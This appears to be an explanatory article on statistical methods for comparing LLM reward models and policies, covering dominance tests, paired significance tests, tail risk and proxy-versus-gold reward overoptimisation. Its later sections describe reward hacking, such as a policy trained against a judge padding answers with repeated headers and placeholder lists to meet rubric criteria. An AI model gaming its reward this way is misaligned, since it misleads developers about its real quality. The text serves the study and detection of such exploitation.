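Subtracting the standard deviation from the average is a simpler way to penalise risk, but it can favour a dominated policy. Suppose one assistant always scores 5 and another scores 5 on 90% of questions and 15 on the rest. The second assistant is never worse, but its average minus its standard deviation is 6 − 3 = 3, compared with 5 for the first.

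### Risk Aware Benchmarking

The distributions of two real policies often cross somewhere, so exact dominance may not settle a comparison. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how far dominance fails. Their first-order violation ratio for A over B is

ε = (sum of squared quantile gaps where B is ahead) / (sum of all squared quantile gaps)

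with integrals in place of sums for continuous scores. The ratio is 0 if A dominates and 1 if B does. The second-order ratio uses running totals of the quantiles, starting from the worst, instead of the quantiles themselves. If there are only two models, the one with a ratio below 0.5 wins.

Subtracting the original assistant's quantiles from the cautious assistant's gives 3, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 and −3. The squares of the positive differences sum to 12, as do the squares of the negative ones, so the first-order ratio is 0.5 and the comparison is a tie. The second-order ratio is 0, so the cautious assistant clearly wins the second-order comparison.

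To rank more than two models, Nitsure and colleagues average each model's violation ratios against all the others and test the differences between these averages. They then rank the models by how many of these tests each one wins.

In one experiment, they compared 12 models on about 5,000 instructions. They scored each response on eight automatic metrics, converted each metric to a rank among all the models' responses, and combined the ranks into one score. Flan-T5 came sixth by the share of comparisons it won, a common leaderboard measure, but last by second-order dominance. It came 11th when they applied the same test to ChatGPT's judgments of the responses. Flan-T5 therefore seems to win many comparisons but also to produce some very poor responses.

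The other experiment measured toxicity. Five models each completed about 20,000 prompts ten times, and half of the prompts were toxic. When the toxicity scores covered the prompt and the completion together, Falcon-40B came last on both the toxic and the non-toxic prompts, but second on the combined set. Exact dominance can't reverse like this if every model has the same mix of prompts, because the distribution function for the combined set is a weighted average of those for the two separate sets. The ranks come from violation ratios, which can reverse, so a high rank on the combined set isn't evidence of dominance.

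### Whether the procedure keeps the pairing

In both experiments, all the models answered the same prompts. Nitsure and colleagues prove that the sample violation ratio is approximately normal in large samples, with a variance proportional to

(1 − λ) Var(v_A) + λ Var(v_B)

Here v_A and v_B describe how much each model's scores move the ratio, and λ is the share of all scores that come from A. The formula has one term per model and no covariance. According to a remark in the appendix, the theorem assumes independent samples, so the two terms can't be added when both models answer the same data, and the variance of v_A + v_B over matched scores should replace them. Higher scores for A lower the ratio and higher scores for B raise it, so the effects of an easy prompt tend to cancel. The corrected variance should therefore be smaller when the models' scores are positively correlated.

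Neither formula produces the published rankings, because the researchers estimate the variance with a bootstrap. The algorithm printed in the appendix resamples each model's scores separately. A bootstrap sample can then include model A's score on a prompt without model B's score on the same prompt, which removes the covariance that the theory accounts for. The proof that the bootstrap works also assumes independent samples. Drawing the prompts once per round and using that draw for every model would preserve the covariance.

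Ignoring a positive correlation usually makes a test too cautious, in which case the significant results would still hold. But two other features of the procedure make the test too lenient.

The printed decision rule divides the bootstrap standard deviation by √n. But each bootstrap sample already contains n scores, so that standard deviation is already the standard error. With 5,000 prompts, the extra division makes the margin about 71 times too small. After the correction for multiple comparisons among 12 models, the margin is 0.05 standard errors instead of 3.4. If two models were tied in the population, software that followed this rule would declare one the winner about 96% of the time. The paper's simulations wouldn't reveal such an error because they measure only how often the tests detect true differences. The rankings would hardly change, but they would follow the sample statistics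 with no allowance for chance.

The theorem's variance formula, as printed, isn't a safe substitute because it depends on the units of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the violation ratio unchanged but divides the formula's variance by 16.

The toxicity data also contain ten completions per prompt, and the algorithm resamples single scores as if all 200,000 per model were independent. This makes the standard error too small, while ignoring the pairing makes it too large. We can work out which error is bigger for a difference between averages. Let K be the number of completions per prompt, ρ the intraclass correlation and c the correlation between the two models' prompt-level means. If both models have the same variances, then

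actual variance / assumed variance = 1 − ρ + Kρ(1 − c)

The two errors cancel when c = 1 − 1/K, for any ρ. With ten completions, this requires a correlation of 0.9 between the prompt-level means. At lower correlations, the standard error is too small overall. With ρ = 0.5 and c = 0.5, the actual variance is three times the assumed variance. The same formula applies to the share of completions below a given score, since that share is an average of zeros and ones. Resampling whole prompts, with all ten completions from every model, would correct both errors.

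### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test doesn't use a bootstrap, so we can calculate directly how dependence affects its statistic. The statistic is the largest gap between the two empirical distribution functions, which give the share of observed scores at or below each value.

Let A and B be two continuous scores for the same prompt or response, and suppose they have the same distribution. Let U and V be the positions of A and B in that distribution, so U = 0.05 means that A is at the 5% quantile. The copula C(u, v) is the probability that U ≤ u and V ≤ v. It describes how the two scores depend on each other, separately from the distribution of each.

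At quantile u, the gap between the empirical distribution functions is

gap(u) = (1/n) Σ [1(Uᵢ ≤ u) − 1(Vᵢ ≤ u)]

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A pair contributes 1 if only A's score is at or below the quantile, −1 if only B's is, and 0 otherwise. The first two outcomes each have probability u − C(u, u), so

Var(gap(u)) = 2(u − C(u, u))/n

If the scores were independent, C(u, u) would be u² and the variance would be 2u(1 − u)/n. The usual p-value is calculated under this assumption. For normally distributed scores with correlation ρ, the ratio of the actual variance to the assumed one at the median is 1 − (2/π) arcsin ρ. The table also gives the ratio at the 5% quantile and the ratio for a difference between averages, which is 1 − ρ.

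| Correlation | Averages | Median | 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| −0.8 | 1.80 | 1.59 | 1.05 |

Dividing z by √(1 − ρ) corrects an unpaired test of averages, but no single factor can correct the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The error varies across quantiles, and two copulas with the same correlation can give different errors. The table also shows that pairing increases precision less in the tail than for the average, at least for normal scores. Two policies whose rewards have a correlation of 0.8 may still have their worst failures on different prompts.

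When the scores from A and B are positively dependent, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects too rarely. If B always equals A, the gap between their empirical distributions is zero everywhere, so the test never rejects. If B has the same distribution as A but ranks the responses in exactly the reverse order, the test rejects about 11% of the time at the 0.05 level in large samples.

The reverse order is easy to construct from the cooking scores. Suppose reward model B gives every answer 10 minus A's score.

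| Prompt | A's scores for the two answers | B's scores for the same answers |
|---|---|---|
| How long should I boil an egg? | 10, 6 | 0, 4 |
| What can replace butter in a cake? | 8, 4 | 2, 6 |
| Why did my bread not rise? | 6, 2 | 4, 8 |
| Can I refreeze a fish stew? | 4, 0 | 6, 10 |

Both reward models give the scores 0, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6, 8 and 10. Their distributions are identical, so each dominates the other in the weak sense defined above. But B ranks the answers in the opposite order to A, so a developer who trained one policy with each would get opposite behaviour. The reversal shows up in the correlation between the scores, which is −1, but not in a comparison of their distributions.

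Stochastic dominance between two reward models is hard to interpret because adding a constant to all of one model's scores can create or destroy it, and such constants are largely arbitrary.

### The Mann–Whitney test

The Mann–Whitney test compares every score from reward model A with every score from reward model B and counts how often B's is higher. If both sets of scores come from the same n prompts, the dependence between them is not negligible, because each score takes part in n comparisons. This is true even though only n of the n² comparisons are between scores from the same prompt.

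Ammous, Bouaziz and colleagues (2022), in *The robusTest package*, give the test's large-sample variance for independent lists as a sum of two terms, one for each list. The terms come from the positions of the scores in the other list's distribution. If A and B have the same distribution, these positions are the U and V defined above, and the test statistic behaves like the average of V − U. Each position has a variance of 1/12, so for paired scores the variance is

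Var(V − U)/n = (1 − ρ_S)/(6n)

where ρ_S is the correlation between U and V, known as Spearman's rank correlation. Independent lists would give 1/(6n). The error therefore has the same form as for an unpaired test of averages, with the rank correlation in place of the ordinary one. For normal scores with a correlation of 0.8, ρ_S is about 0.79 and the false positive rate at the 0.05 level is about 0.002%. With a correlation of −0.8, it is about 14%.

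The evaluator can correct this by calculating the variance from the pairs. For each pair, the evaluator adds the share of B's scores above A's score to the share of A's scores below B's score. The standard deviation of these sums, divided by √n, is a valid standard error in large samples.

This correction also solves a problem with independent lists. The usual Mann–Whitney p-value assumes that the two distributions are identical under the null hypothesis, although evaluators sometimes read the test as a comparison of medians. In one simulation, Ammous and colleagues compared scores spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 with three times as many scores concentrated around zero. Neither list tended to be higher, but the usual test rejected 16% to 19% of the time at the 0.05 level, compared with 5% to 6% for their corrected version for independent lists.

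### Tests that keep the pairs together

Methods that account for the pairing test different null hypotheses, even when evaluators use them for the same purpose. For example, suppose three kinds of response are equally common. Reward model A scores them 1, 2 and 3, and reward model B scores them 2, 3 and 1. The two reward distributions are identical, but the differences A − B are −1, −1 and 2.

| Method | Null hypothesis | True in the example? |
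|---|---|---|
| Swapping scores within pairs | (A, B) and (B, A) are equally likely | No |
| Centred bootstrap of pairs | A and B have the same distribution | Yes |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | A − B is symmetric around zero | No |
| Sign test | A is higher as often as B | No |

Swapping the two scores within randomly chosen pairs gives an exact test for any statistic if the pairs are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when A and B are swapped. This is a stronger condition than A and B having the same distribution. The pairs in the example are not exchangeable, because (1, 2) is common and (2, 1) never occurs.

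With many pairs, the swap test based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap is approximately valid for the hypothesis of equal distributions, even without exchangeability. Swapping a pair only reverses the sign of its contribution to the gap, at all quantiles together. The variance of the gap at each quantile, and its covariance between quantiles, are therefore the same after swapping as under that hypothesis. Only the exact guarantee in small samples requires exchangeability.

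The centred bootstrap is aimed directly at equal distributions:

1. Draw n pairs from the data with replacement, keeping both scores of each pair.
2. At every score level, calculate the gap between the two distribution functions in this resample and subtract the gap in the original data.
3. Record the largest absolute value, and repeat the process perhaps a thousand times.
4. The p-value is the share of recorded values at least as large as the largest gap in the original data.

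Step 2 removes any real difference between the distributions, so the resamples show only how much the gap varies by chance. If each prompt has several responses, the evaluator should draw whole prompts in step 1 instead of single pairs.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by absolute size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative differences. Ammous and colleagues point out that its usual p-value is valid only if the differences are symmetric, and they give a corrected version for other cases. The corrected version still tests a hypothesis about the differences, namely that the sum of two drawn at random is positive as often as negative.

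In the example, the sum is positive with probability 5/9. With 900 responses, the Wilcoxon test would typically give a z of about 3 and favour A, which scores higher less often but by a larger margin. The sign test would strongly favour B, which scores higher on two thirds of the responses. Both results describe the differences correctly, but neither shows that the score distributions differ.

A test of the violation ratio needs a bootstrap of pairs without the centring in step 2, because its null hypothesis is a ratio of at least 0.5 rather than equal distributions. If the distributions are nearly equal, the ratio's numerator and denominator are both close to zero, so the ratio is unstable and its bootstrap standard error is unreliable. An evaluator who expects a small difference would do better to compare the average of the worst 5% of scores.

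### SHARP: tail risk on 901 shared prompts

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) compares tails in this way. The researchers gave 11 language models the same 901 socially sensitive prompts, and three judge models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated every response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability. For each response, the researchers combined these ratings into four harm levels h between 0 and 1 and calculated a total risk of −Σ log(1 − h), so a response that is bad in several ways gets a very high score. Their main measure is the average risk on each model's worst 5% of prompts.

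Two of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the 11 models under test.

The statistical tests all preserve the pairing by prompt. A Friedman test on the models' rankings within each prompt gave a statistic of 1,629.9 with 10 degrees of freedom, so chance can't plausibly explain the differences. The effect size, Kendall's W, was 0.181 on a scale from 0 (no agreement across prompts) to 1 (the same ranking on every prompt). The models differ systematically, but their order varies a lot from prompt to prompt. Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, found significant differences in 87% of the 55 pairs of models.

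A model could rank well on most prompts and still give catastrophic responses to a few, and neither of these tests specifically measures that lower tail. To compare tails, Abhishek and colleagues resampled prompts 10,000 times, using the same draw for all models, and found that 80% of the pairs differed significantly in the average of their worst 5% of responses. With 901 prompts, this average depends on about 45 responses per model, so it is much less precise than the overall average.

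Differences between prompts accounted for 25.8% of the variance in risk, and differences between models for 13.9%. These shares imply an average correlation of about 0.23 between two models' scores on the same prompt. Pairing would reduce the variance of the difference between their averages by roughly a quarter, a smaller gain than on the right-or-wrong benchmarks Wang and Kotawala studied.

Abhishek and colleagues argue that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail risk, but their published results don't show this. Among pairs of models with a twofold difference in tail risk, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the closest averages, and these aren't similar, at 0.158 and 0.449. The 11 models rank the same by average risk as by tail risk, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places, so on these prompts the tail measure would rarely change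 a developer's choice of model. The researchers acknowledge that low risk may also reflect refusals.

### Training against a reference policy's cost distribution

A developer can also use dominance as a training target. HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF limit only a policy's average cost, so very safe responses can make up for harmful ones. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace that limit with a comparison between the policy's whole cost distribution and that of a reference policy, the model before reinforcement learning. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), maximises reward subject to

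average over all quantiles of max(0, reference cost − policy cost) ≥ κ

The method sorts each policy's costs separately and compares them quantile by quantile, without matching them by prompt. The constraint therefore means the same thing whether or not the policies share prompts. Sharing prompts would affect only how precisely the developer can estimate the gaps between quantiles. In the evaluation, all policies answered the same test prompts from BeaverTails. It is unclear from the description of training whether the reference policy answers the same prompts as the policy being trained.

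The constraint is weaker than dominance because it ignores quantiles at which the new policy is worse. Suppose the reference policy always has a cost of 0, and the new policy has a cost of −30 on half its responses and 30 on the other half. The left side of the constraint is then 15, which satisfies the constraint at κ = 10, the value used in the experiments. But the average cost is still 0, and half the responses are much more harmful than the reference policy's.

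The theoretical result guarantees that the average cost falls by at least κ minus the total of the reverse gaps, where the new policy is worse. Chittepu and colleagues state that these gaps typically approach zero near the end of training, but they report only the difference between the two directions, so a reader can't check this.

RAD can also give more weight to high costs. The guarantee then applies to the corresponding weighted average, such as the average of the worst 10% of costs, under the same condition.

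The experiments compared RAD with Safe RLHF on the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. According to the cost model used in training, 93% of Safe RLHF's responses were safe. For RAD, the share was 97% when it weighted only the worst 10% of costs, 92% with equal weights, and 88% with nearly all the weight around the 90% quantile, so its advantage depends on the weighting. The version trained on the worst 10% had lower costs in the tail than Safe RLHF but, as one would expect, a higher average cost. With equal weights, RAD's average cost was lower than Safe RLHF's, but the difference was smaller than its standard deviation over three training runs.

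These guarantees apply to exact cost distributions, and RAD has no held-out safety test like the one in HC-RLHF. A developer could add one with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error of an empirical distribution function at all cost levels at once. With 4,000 held-out prompts, each policy's observed function is within 2.3 percentage points of the true one at every cost level, with at least 97.5% probability. By the union bound, this holds for both policies with at least 95% probability. The developer could then claim an improvement at every cost level where the observed gap exceeds 4.7 points. If the reference policy exceeds a cost level less than 4.7% of the time, the gap there can't be that large, so this test can't certify an improvement in the most extreme part of the tail.

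## Proxy and gold scores of the same optimised outputs

In the comparisons of two reward models so far, neither model had influenced the responses it scored. Developers also compare a proxy score, which training or selection pushes upwards, with a gold score, which they trust more but which is impractical to optimise directly. The two scores of each output are still statistically dependent, and a paired test accounts for that. But optimisation favours outputs whose proxy scores are too high, so the proxy score is a biased measure of quality, however the evaluator calculates the standard error.

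### The Rubric Dropout experiments

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained language models to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A judge model marked which criteria a response met, and the reward was the weighted share met. GPT-4o-mini, the judge during training, gave the proxy score. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, gave the gold score.

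Every 20 training steps, the policy answered a separate set of test questions, and both judges graded the same responses. The medical test had 1,000 questions from HealthBench-Hard, with rubrics written by physicians. In the main run, with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In the science run, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

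At any one checkpoint (a saved version of the policy), each judge's scores are i.i.d. if the test questions are random draws, because training used other questions. The average proxy score is then an unbiased estimate of the policy's expected proxy score, but it is a misleading measure of quality. Late in training, the responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content.

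To make such shortcuts less rewarding, Yang and colleagues left out a random part of each rubric at every training step. Leaving out half the criteria raised the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science questions. Nearly all their results come from one training run per setting, so a test across questions can compare only those particular policies. They ran one setting twice, a 4-billion-parameter model with half the medical criteria left out. Its gold averages were 26.2% and 23.1%, and the run with full rubrics averaged 23.2%. Chance differences between runs can therefore be as large as the medical gains.

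The proxy–gold design comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller proxies on its preferences. They then optimised policies against the proxies and treated the gap between proxy and gold scores as the shortfall between predicted and actual reward. Larger policies performed better than smaller ones, but the gaps were very similar. The gold score is the true objective by definition in that design, whereas in the Rubric Dropout experiments it comes from a stronger judge that can also make mistakes.

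### Estimating the gap and its change

Let P_i(s) and G_i(s) be the proxy and gold scores of the response to prompt i at checkpoint s. The gap for that response is

D_i(s) = P_i(s) − G_i(s)

The average of these differences estimates the proxy–gold gap, with the usual paired standard error. To test whether the gap widened between checkpoints s and t, the evaluator takes a difference of differences for each prompt:

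W_i = D_i(t) − D_i(s)

The average of the W_i estimates the change, again with the paired standard error. The table gives invented scores for the cooking assistant.

| Prompt | Early proxy, gold | Late proxy, gold | Early gap | Late gap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long should I boil an egg? | 7, 6 | 9, 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| What can replace butter in a cake? | 6, 5 | 8, 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
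| Why did my bread not rise? | 5, 2 | 7, 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Can I refreeze a fish stew? | 4, 1 | 7, 0 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

The gap widens by 3 points on average, with a standard error of 0.41. Treating the early and late gaps as independent would give 1.08, because the questions with the largest gaps are the same at both checkpoints. (Four questions are too few for a real test, but the arithmetic is the same for a thousand.)

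The gap also widens when both scores rise but the proxy score rises faster, so the evaluator should test the change in gold scores separately. Here the average gold score falls from 3.5 to 2.75.

Measuring the fall from the highest gold score tends to overstate it, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high. The medical run had 30 checkpoints. If the true gold score never changed and random variation in the responses gave each measurement a standard error of 0.8 points (an invented figure), the highest measurement would still average about 1.6 points above the true score. The medical gold average over steps 400 to 600 was only 3.0 points below the peak, so this bias could account for a sizeable part of the fall. It can't plausibly explain the 22-point fall in the science run. An evaluator can avoid the bias by choosing the peak on half the prompts and measuring the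 fall on the other half.

### A common scale

In the Rubric Dropout experiments, both judges decide whether a response meets the same criteria, so their scores have the same unit. At step 600 of the medical run, 41.5% of the criteria were accepted by the proxy judge alone and 2.5% by the gold judge alone, a gap of 39 points. Yang and colleagues don't interpret the size of the gap, because a stricter judge gives lower scores to any policy. They rely instead on the two scores moving in opposite directions.

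Average scores that move in opposite directions are stronger evidence of exploitation than a widening gap. If one judge always gave twice the score of the other, their scores could rise from 20 and 10 to 40 and 20, doubling the gap without any exploitation. Neither a constant offset nor a difference in units can make one average rise while the other falls. A gold judge whose errors change with the policy could, for example if it marked down long lists regardless of their content. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out from the scores alone.

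Two reward models usually have different offsets and units, so the raw gap between their scores means little. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines the gap only for scores with a declared common scale and suggests also reporting the gap minus the original policy's gap. As with Wen and colleagues' measure, this subtraction removes each reward model's offset if both policies answer the same prompts, but it doesn't give the two scores the same unit.

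Dividing scores by a standard deviation is one way to set their unit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) measures proxy and gold scores as gains over unselected responses. It then divides the gold gains by a fixed reference standard deviation and each proxy's gains by that proxy's own standard deviation.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, also standardised the scores before comparing them. They scored responses to 2,000 held-out instructions every 300 training steps and retrained the proxy on new preferences in each of four rounds. The gap between the average proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but by smaller amounts in later rounds. They also measured the distance between the two score distributions with MMD, the statistic from the API audits, and it still rose late in training in every round. Like any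 comparison of distributions, MMD does not measure how the proxy ranks individual responses.

### Best-of-n selection

A developer can optimise against a proxy without training the policy. In best-of-n selection, the policy samples n responses to each prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The winner depends only on the prompt and the random numbers used to sample its n responses. If these are i.i.d. across prompts, so are the winners' scores.

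But the scores describe the best-of-n policy, not the original one. For each prompt, the winning score is an order statistic, a value defined by its rank among several draws. If a single score is at most t with probability F(t), the highest of n is at most t with probability F(t)ⁿ. With n = 16, half the winners are in the top 4.2% of the original policy's responses to their prompts.

Suppose a response's true quality Q and the proxy's error E are independent standard normal variables, and the proxy score is P = Q + E. We sample 16 responses independently and select the one with the highest proxy score. The highest of 16 independent standard normal values averages 1.77. (*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper limit of √(2 ln n) for this average, which is 2.35 for n = 16.) The proxy score has a standard deviation of √2, so the selected response's proxy score averages 1.77 × √2 =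 2.50. Quality and error have equal variances, so each contributes half of this on average. The selected response's true quality therefore averages 1.25, and the proxy overstates it by an average of 1.25.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for choosing the best-measured of several candidates:

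overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ

Here h² is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from true quality, σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and κ is the expected maximum of the same number of standard normal values. In the example, h²σκ = 0.5 × 1.41 × 1.77 = 1.25.

Halving every proxy score would remove the average gap, because the winner's proxy score would then average 1.25. The same responses would win, with the same quality. Selection can improve quality even when the proxy overstates it. The winners in the example are 1.25 points better than an average response, and with n = 256 they would be about 2.0 points better.

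### When selection lowers quality

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out when a larger n makes the winners worse. Let q(u) be the average quality of responses at quantile u of the proxy's scores. The winner's expected quality is

V(n) = ∫ q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1

As n grows, the weight n · uⁿ⁻¹ concentrates near u = 1, so V(n) depends more on q(u) at the proxy's highest scores. V(n) can fall as n grows only if q(u) falls somewhere as u increases.

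If quality is bounded and the proxy's errors are independent of it, the result depends on how common extreme errors are. Quality keeps rising with n when the errors are normally distributed. If extreme errors are much more common, as with a Student's t distribution, quality eventually returns to the original policy's average, because the highest scores then reflect the error more than the response.

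Normally distributed errors can also cause harm if they vary more for bad responses, as *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) also concludes. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right. The right answers' proxy scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. Right answers score higher on average, but the very highest scores mostly belong to wrong answers.

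| n | Share of winners that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 4 | 49% |
| 16 | 18% |

Gold quality V(n) can turn more than once as n increases, even when the gold score is bounded. If q(u) were 1 + u − 0.87u¹⁰ + 0.46u¹⁰⁰, for example, V(n) would rise until about n = 4, fall until about n = 50 and then rise again. A developer who stops at the first fall may therefore miss a later improvement. Khalaf and colleagues claim that V(n) turns at most once for any bounded gold score, which is too strong. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker result, that V(n) has no more turning points than q(u).

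Gui and colleagues used the PPE data, which has 32 responses per prompt, to find out how often selection lowers quality in practice. They examined 13 reward models on five tasks. In six of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses by proxy score was less accurate than the average response. All six were on MBPP+, a set of programming problems.

With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy on MBPP+ peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32 (95% interval 1.8 to 10.0). The interval accounts for choosing the peak from the same data. With three other reward models, accuracy was highest without selection. By n = 32, it had fallen by 17.1 points with InternLM2-7B, 16.5 with Starling-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B.

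They also tested four reward models on two sets of maths problems with 256 answers per problem. When the models were given both the question and the answer, no fall in accuracy was statistically significant. The clearest failure occurred when the Tulu reward model was given only the answers. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6.0 points lower at n = 256. These results suggest that harmful selection is uncommon for current reward models at moderate n, but we can't tell from the data what would happen with more responses than the researchers collected.

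### A second scorer with correlated errors

A developer without a gold score might check the winners with a second reward model. Suppose its score is Q + E′, where E′ is also a standard normal error, independent of quality and jointly normal with the first model's error E. Let c be the correlation between E and E′. The winner's first error averages 1.25, so its second error averages 1.25c. The second model's average score for the winners is therefore

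1.25 + 1.25c = 1.25(1 + c)

| Error correlation c | Second model's average | Gap between the two models | First model's true overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.87 | 0.62 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.37 | 0.12 | 1.25 |

The second model is an unbiased check only if c = 0. If the errors are strongly correlated, the gap between the models is small even though both overstate quality. A small gap between a proxy and a supposed gold score is therefore reassuring only if their errors are known to be nearly independent.

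An evaluator can't determine c from the two scores alone. In the example, their correlation is (1 + c)/2, so a correlation of 0.75 would mean that c is 0.5. But the scores of two more accurate models would also have a correlation of 0.75 if their errors were independent and each had a variance of one third. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator needs a trusted measure of quality for at least some of the responses.

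In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. They also had models rate how well CVs fitted jobs, measured each model's error as the difference between its rating and a human one, and correlated these errors across models. Errors were substantially correlated, and more so for more accurate models.

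The correlation between rating differences may exaggerate c, because both differences contain the same human rating. If the noise in that rating had the same variance as each model's error, two models with independent errors would still show a correlation of 0.5. The multiple-choice results avoid this problem, but they concern language models answering questions rather than reward models. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern among judges, whose wrong verdicts usually coincided when Jev was confidently wrong.

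Correlated errors also limit what a developer can gain by averaging several reward models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) uses the same algebra as the design effect. If each of k models has an error variance of 1, their average has an error variance of

[1 + (k − 1)c]/k

With c = 0.5, the variance of the average score's error can't fall below 0.5. Even if we averaged the scores of a very large number of models, the quality of the best-of-16 winner would rise only from 1.25 to 1.44, and the overstatement would fall only from 1.25 to 0.72. Disagreement between the models can reveal their individual errors but not an error they all make, such as scoring long answers too highly.

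The correlation may also differ between ordinary and optimised outputs. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that a reward model can be accurate on the original policy's typical responses and inaccurate on those that best-of-n selects. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* therefore recommends measuring the errors on outputs of the optimised policy. Choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee a low c.

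### Correcting dependence and selection

Dependence between the scores distorts the standard error, and selection biases the estimate. Suppose a developer applies best-of-16 to 400 prompts and checks the winners with the second reward model, with c = 0.5. The two models' average scores differ by about 0.62. A two-sample test would use a standard error of 0.067 for this difference, but the correct value is 0.048, which the paired test uses.

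The second model gives the winners an average score of 1.87, and a valid 95% interval for its expected score is about 1.77 to 1.98. The winners' true quality is 1.25, far below that interval. Pairing doesn't change the 1.87, and collecting more prompts only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

If the bias comes from chance in the sample, new responses remove it. Suppose a developer tests 16 equally good versions of the cooking assistant on 100 separate questions each, and each version's average reward has a standard error of 0.3. The highest average will overstate its version's expected reward by about 0.53. If that version then answers new questions, its new average is unbiased.

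The bias can be larger if a developer accepts every change that appears to help. A change that lowers the expected reward by one standard error has a 16% chance of producing a positive measurement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* calculates that these positive measurements are too high by 1.53 standard errors on average, so the developer would see an average gain of about half a standard error from a harmful change.

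Sampling new responses doesn't remove errors built into the proxy. If the developer runs best-of-16 again on new prompts, the proxy will again overstate the winners' quality by 1.25 on average. A policy that has learned to use templates to get high scores from the training judge will also use them on new questions.

Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found the same problem outside language models. They studied decision rules learned from past data. Analysts often estimate the benefits of such rules with another model fitted to data. These estimates showed gains of around 60% even when the true effect was zero. This happened even with accurate models, randomised treatment in the past data, and separate data for learning and evaluation.

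Detecting errors built into the proxy requires a different measure of quality, such as a program that checks the answers, human ratings or a reward model whose errors are independent of the proxy's. Training that reward model on separate data helps only to the extent that it makes the two models' errors less correlated. Wahi notes that new prompts can expose answers memorised from earlier cases, while a second evaluator can expose behaviour that exploits the first.

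If a developer uses gold scores to choose a checkpoint or a value of n, they have also selected on the gold score, so the final estimate needs prompts that were not used for that choice. Gui and colleagues chose a limit on n using half of the prompts and measured the result on the other half. Compared with always using n = 32, the limit raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 percentage points across all 65 combinations and 9.2 points across the six where the proxy's top scores were unreliable.
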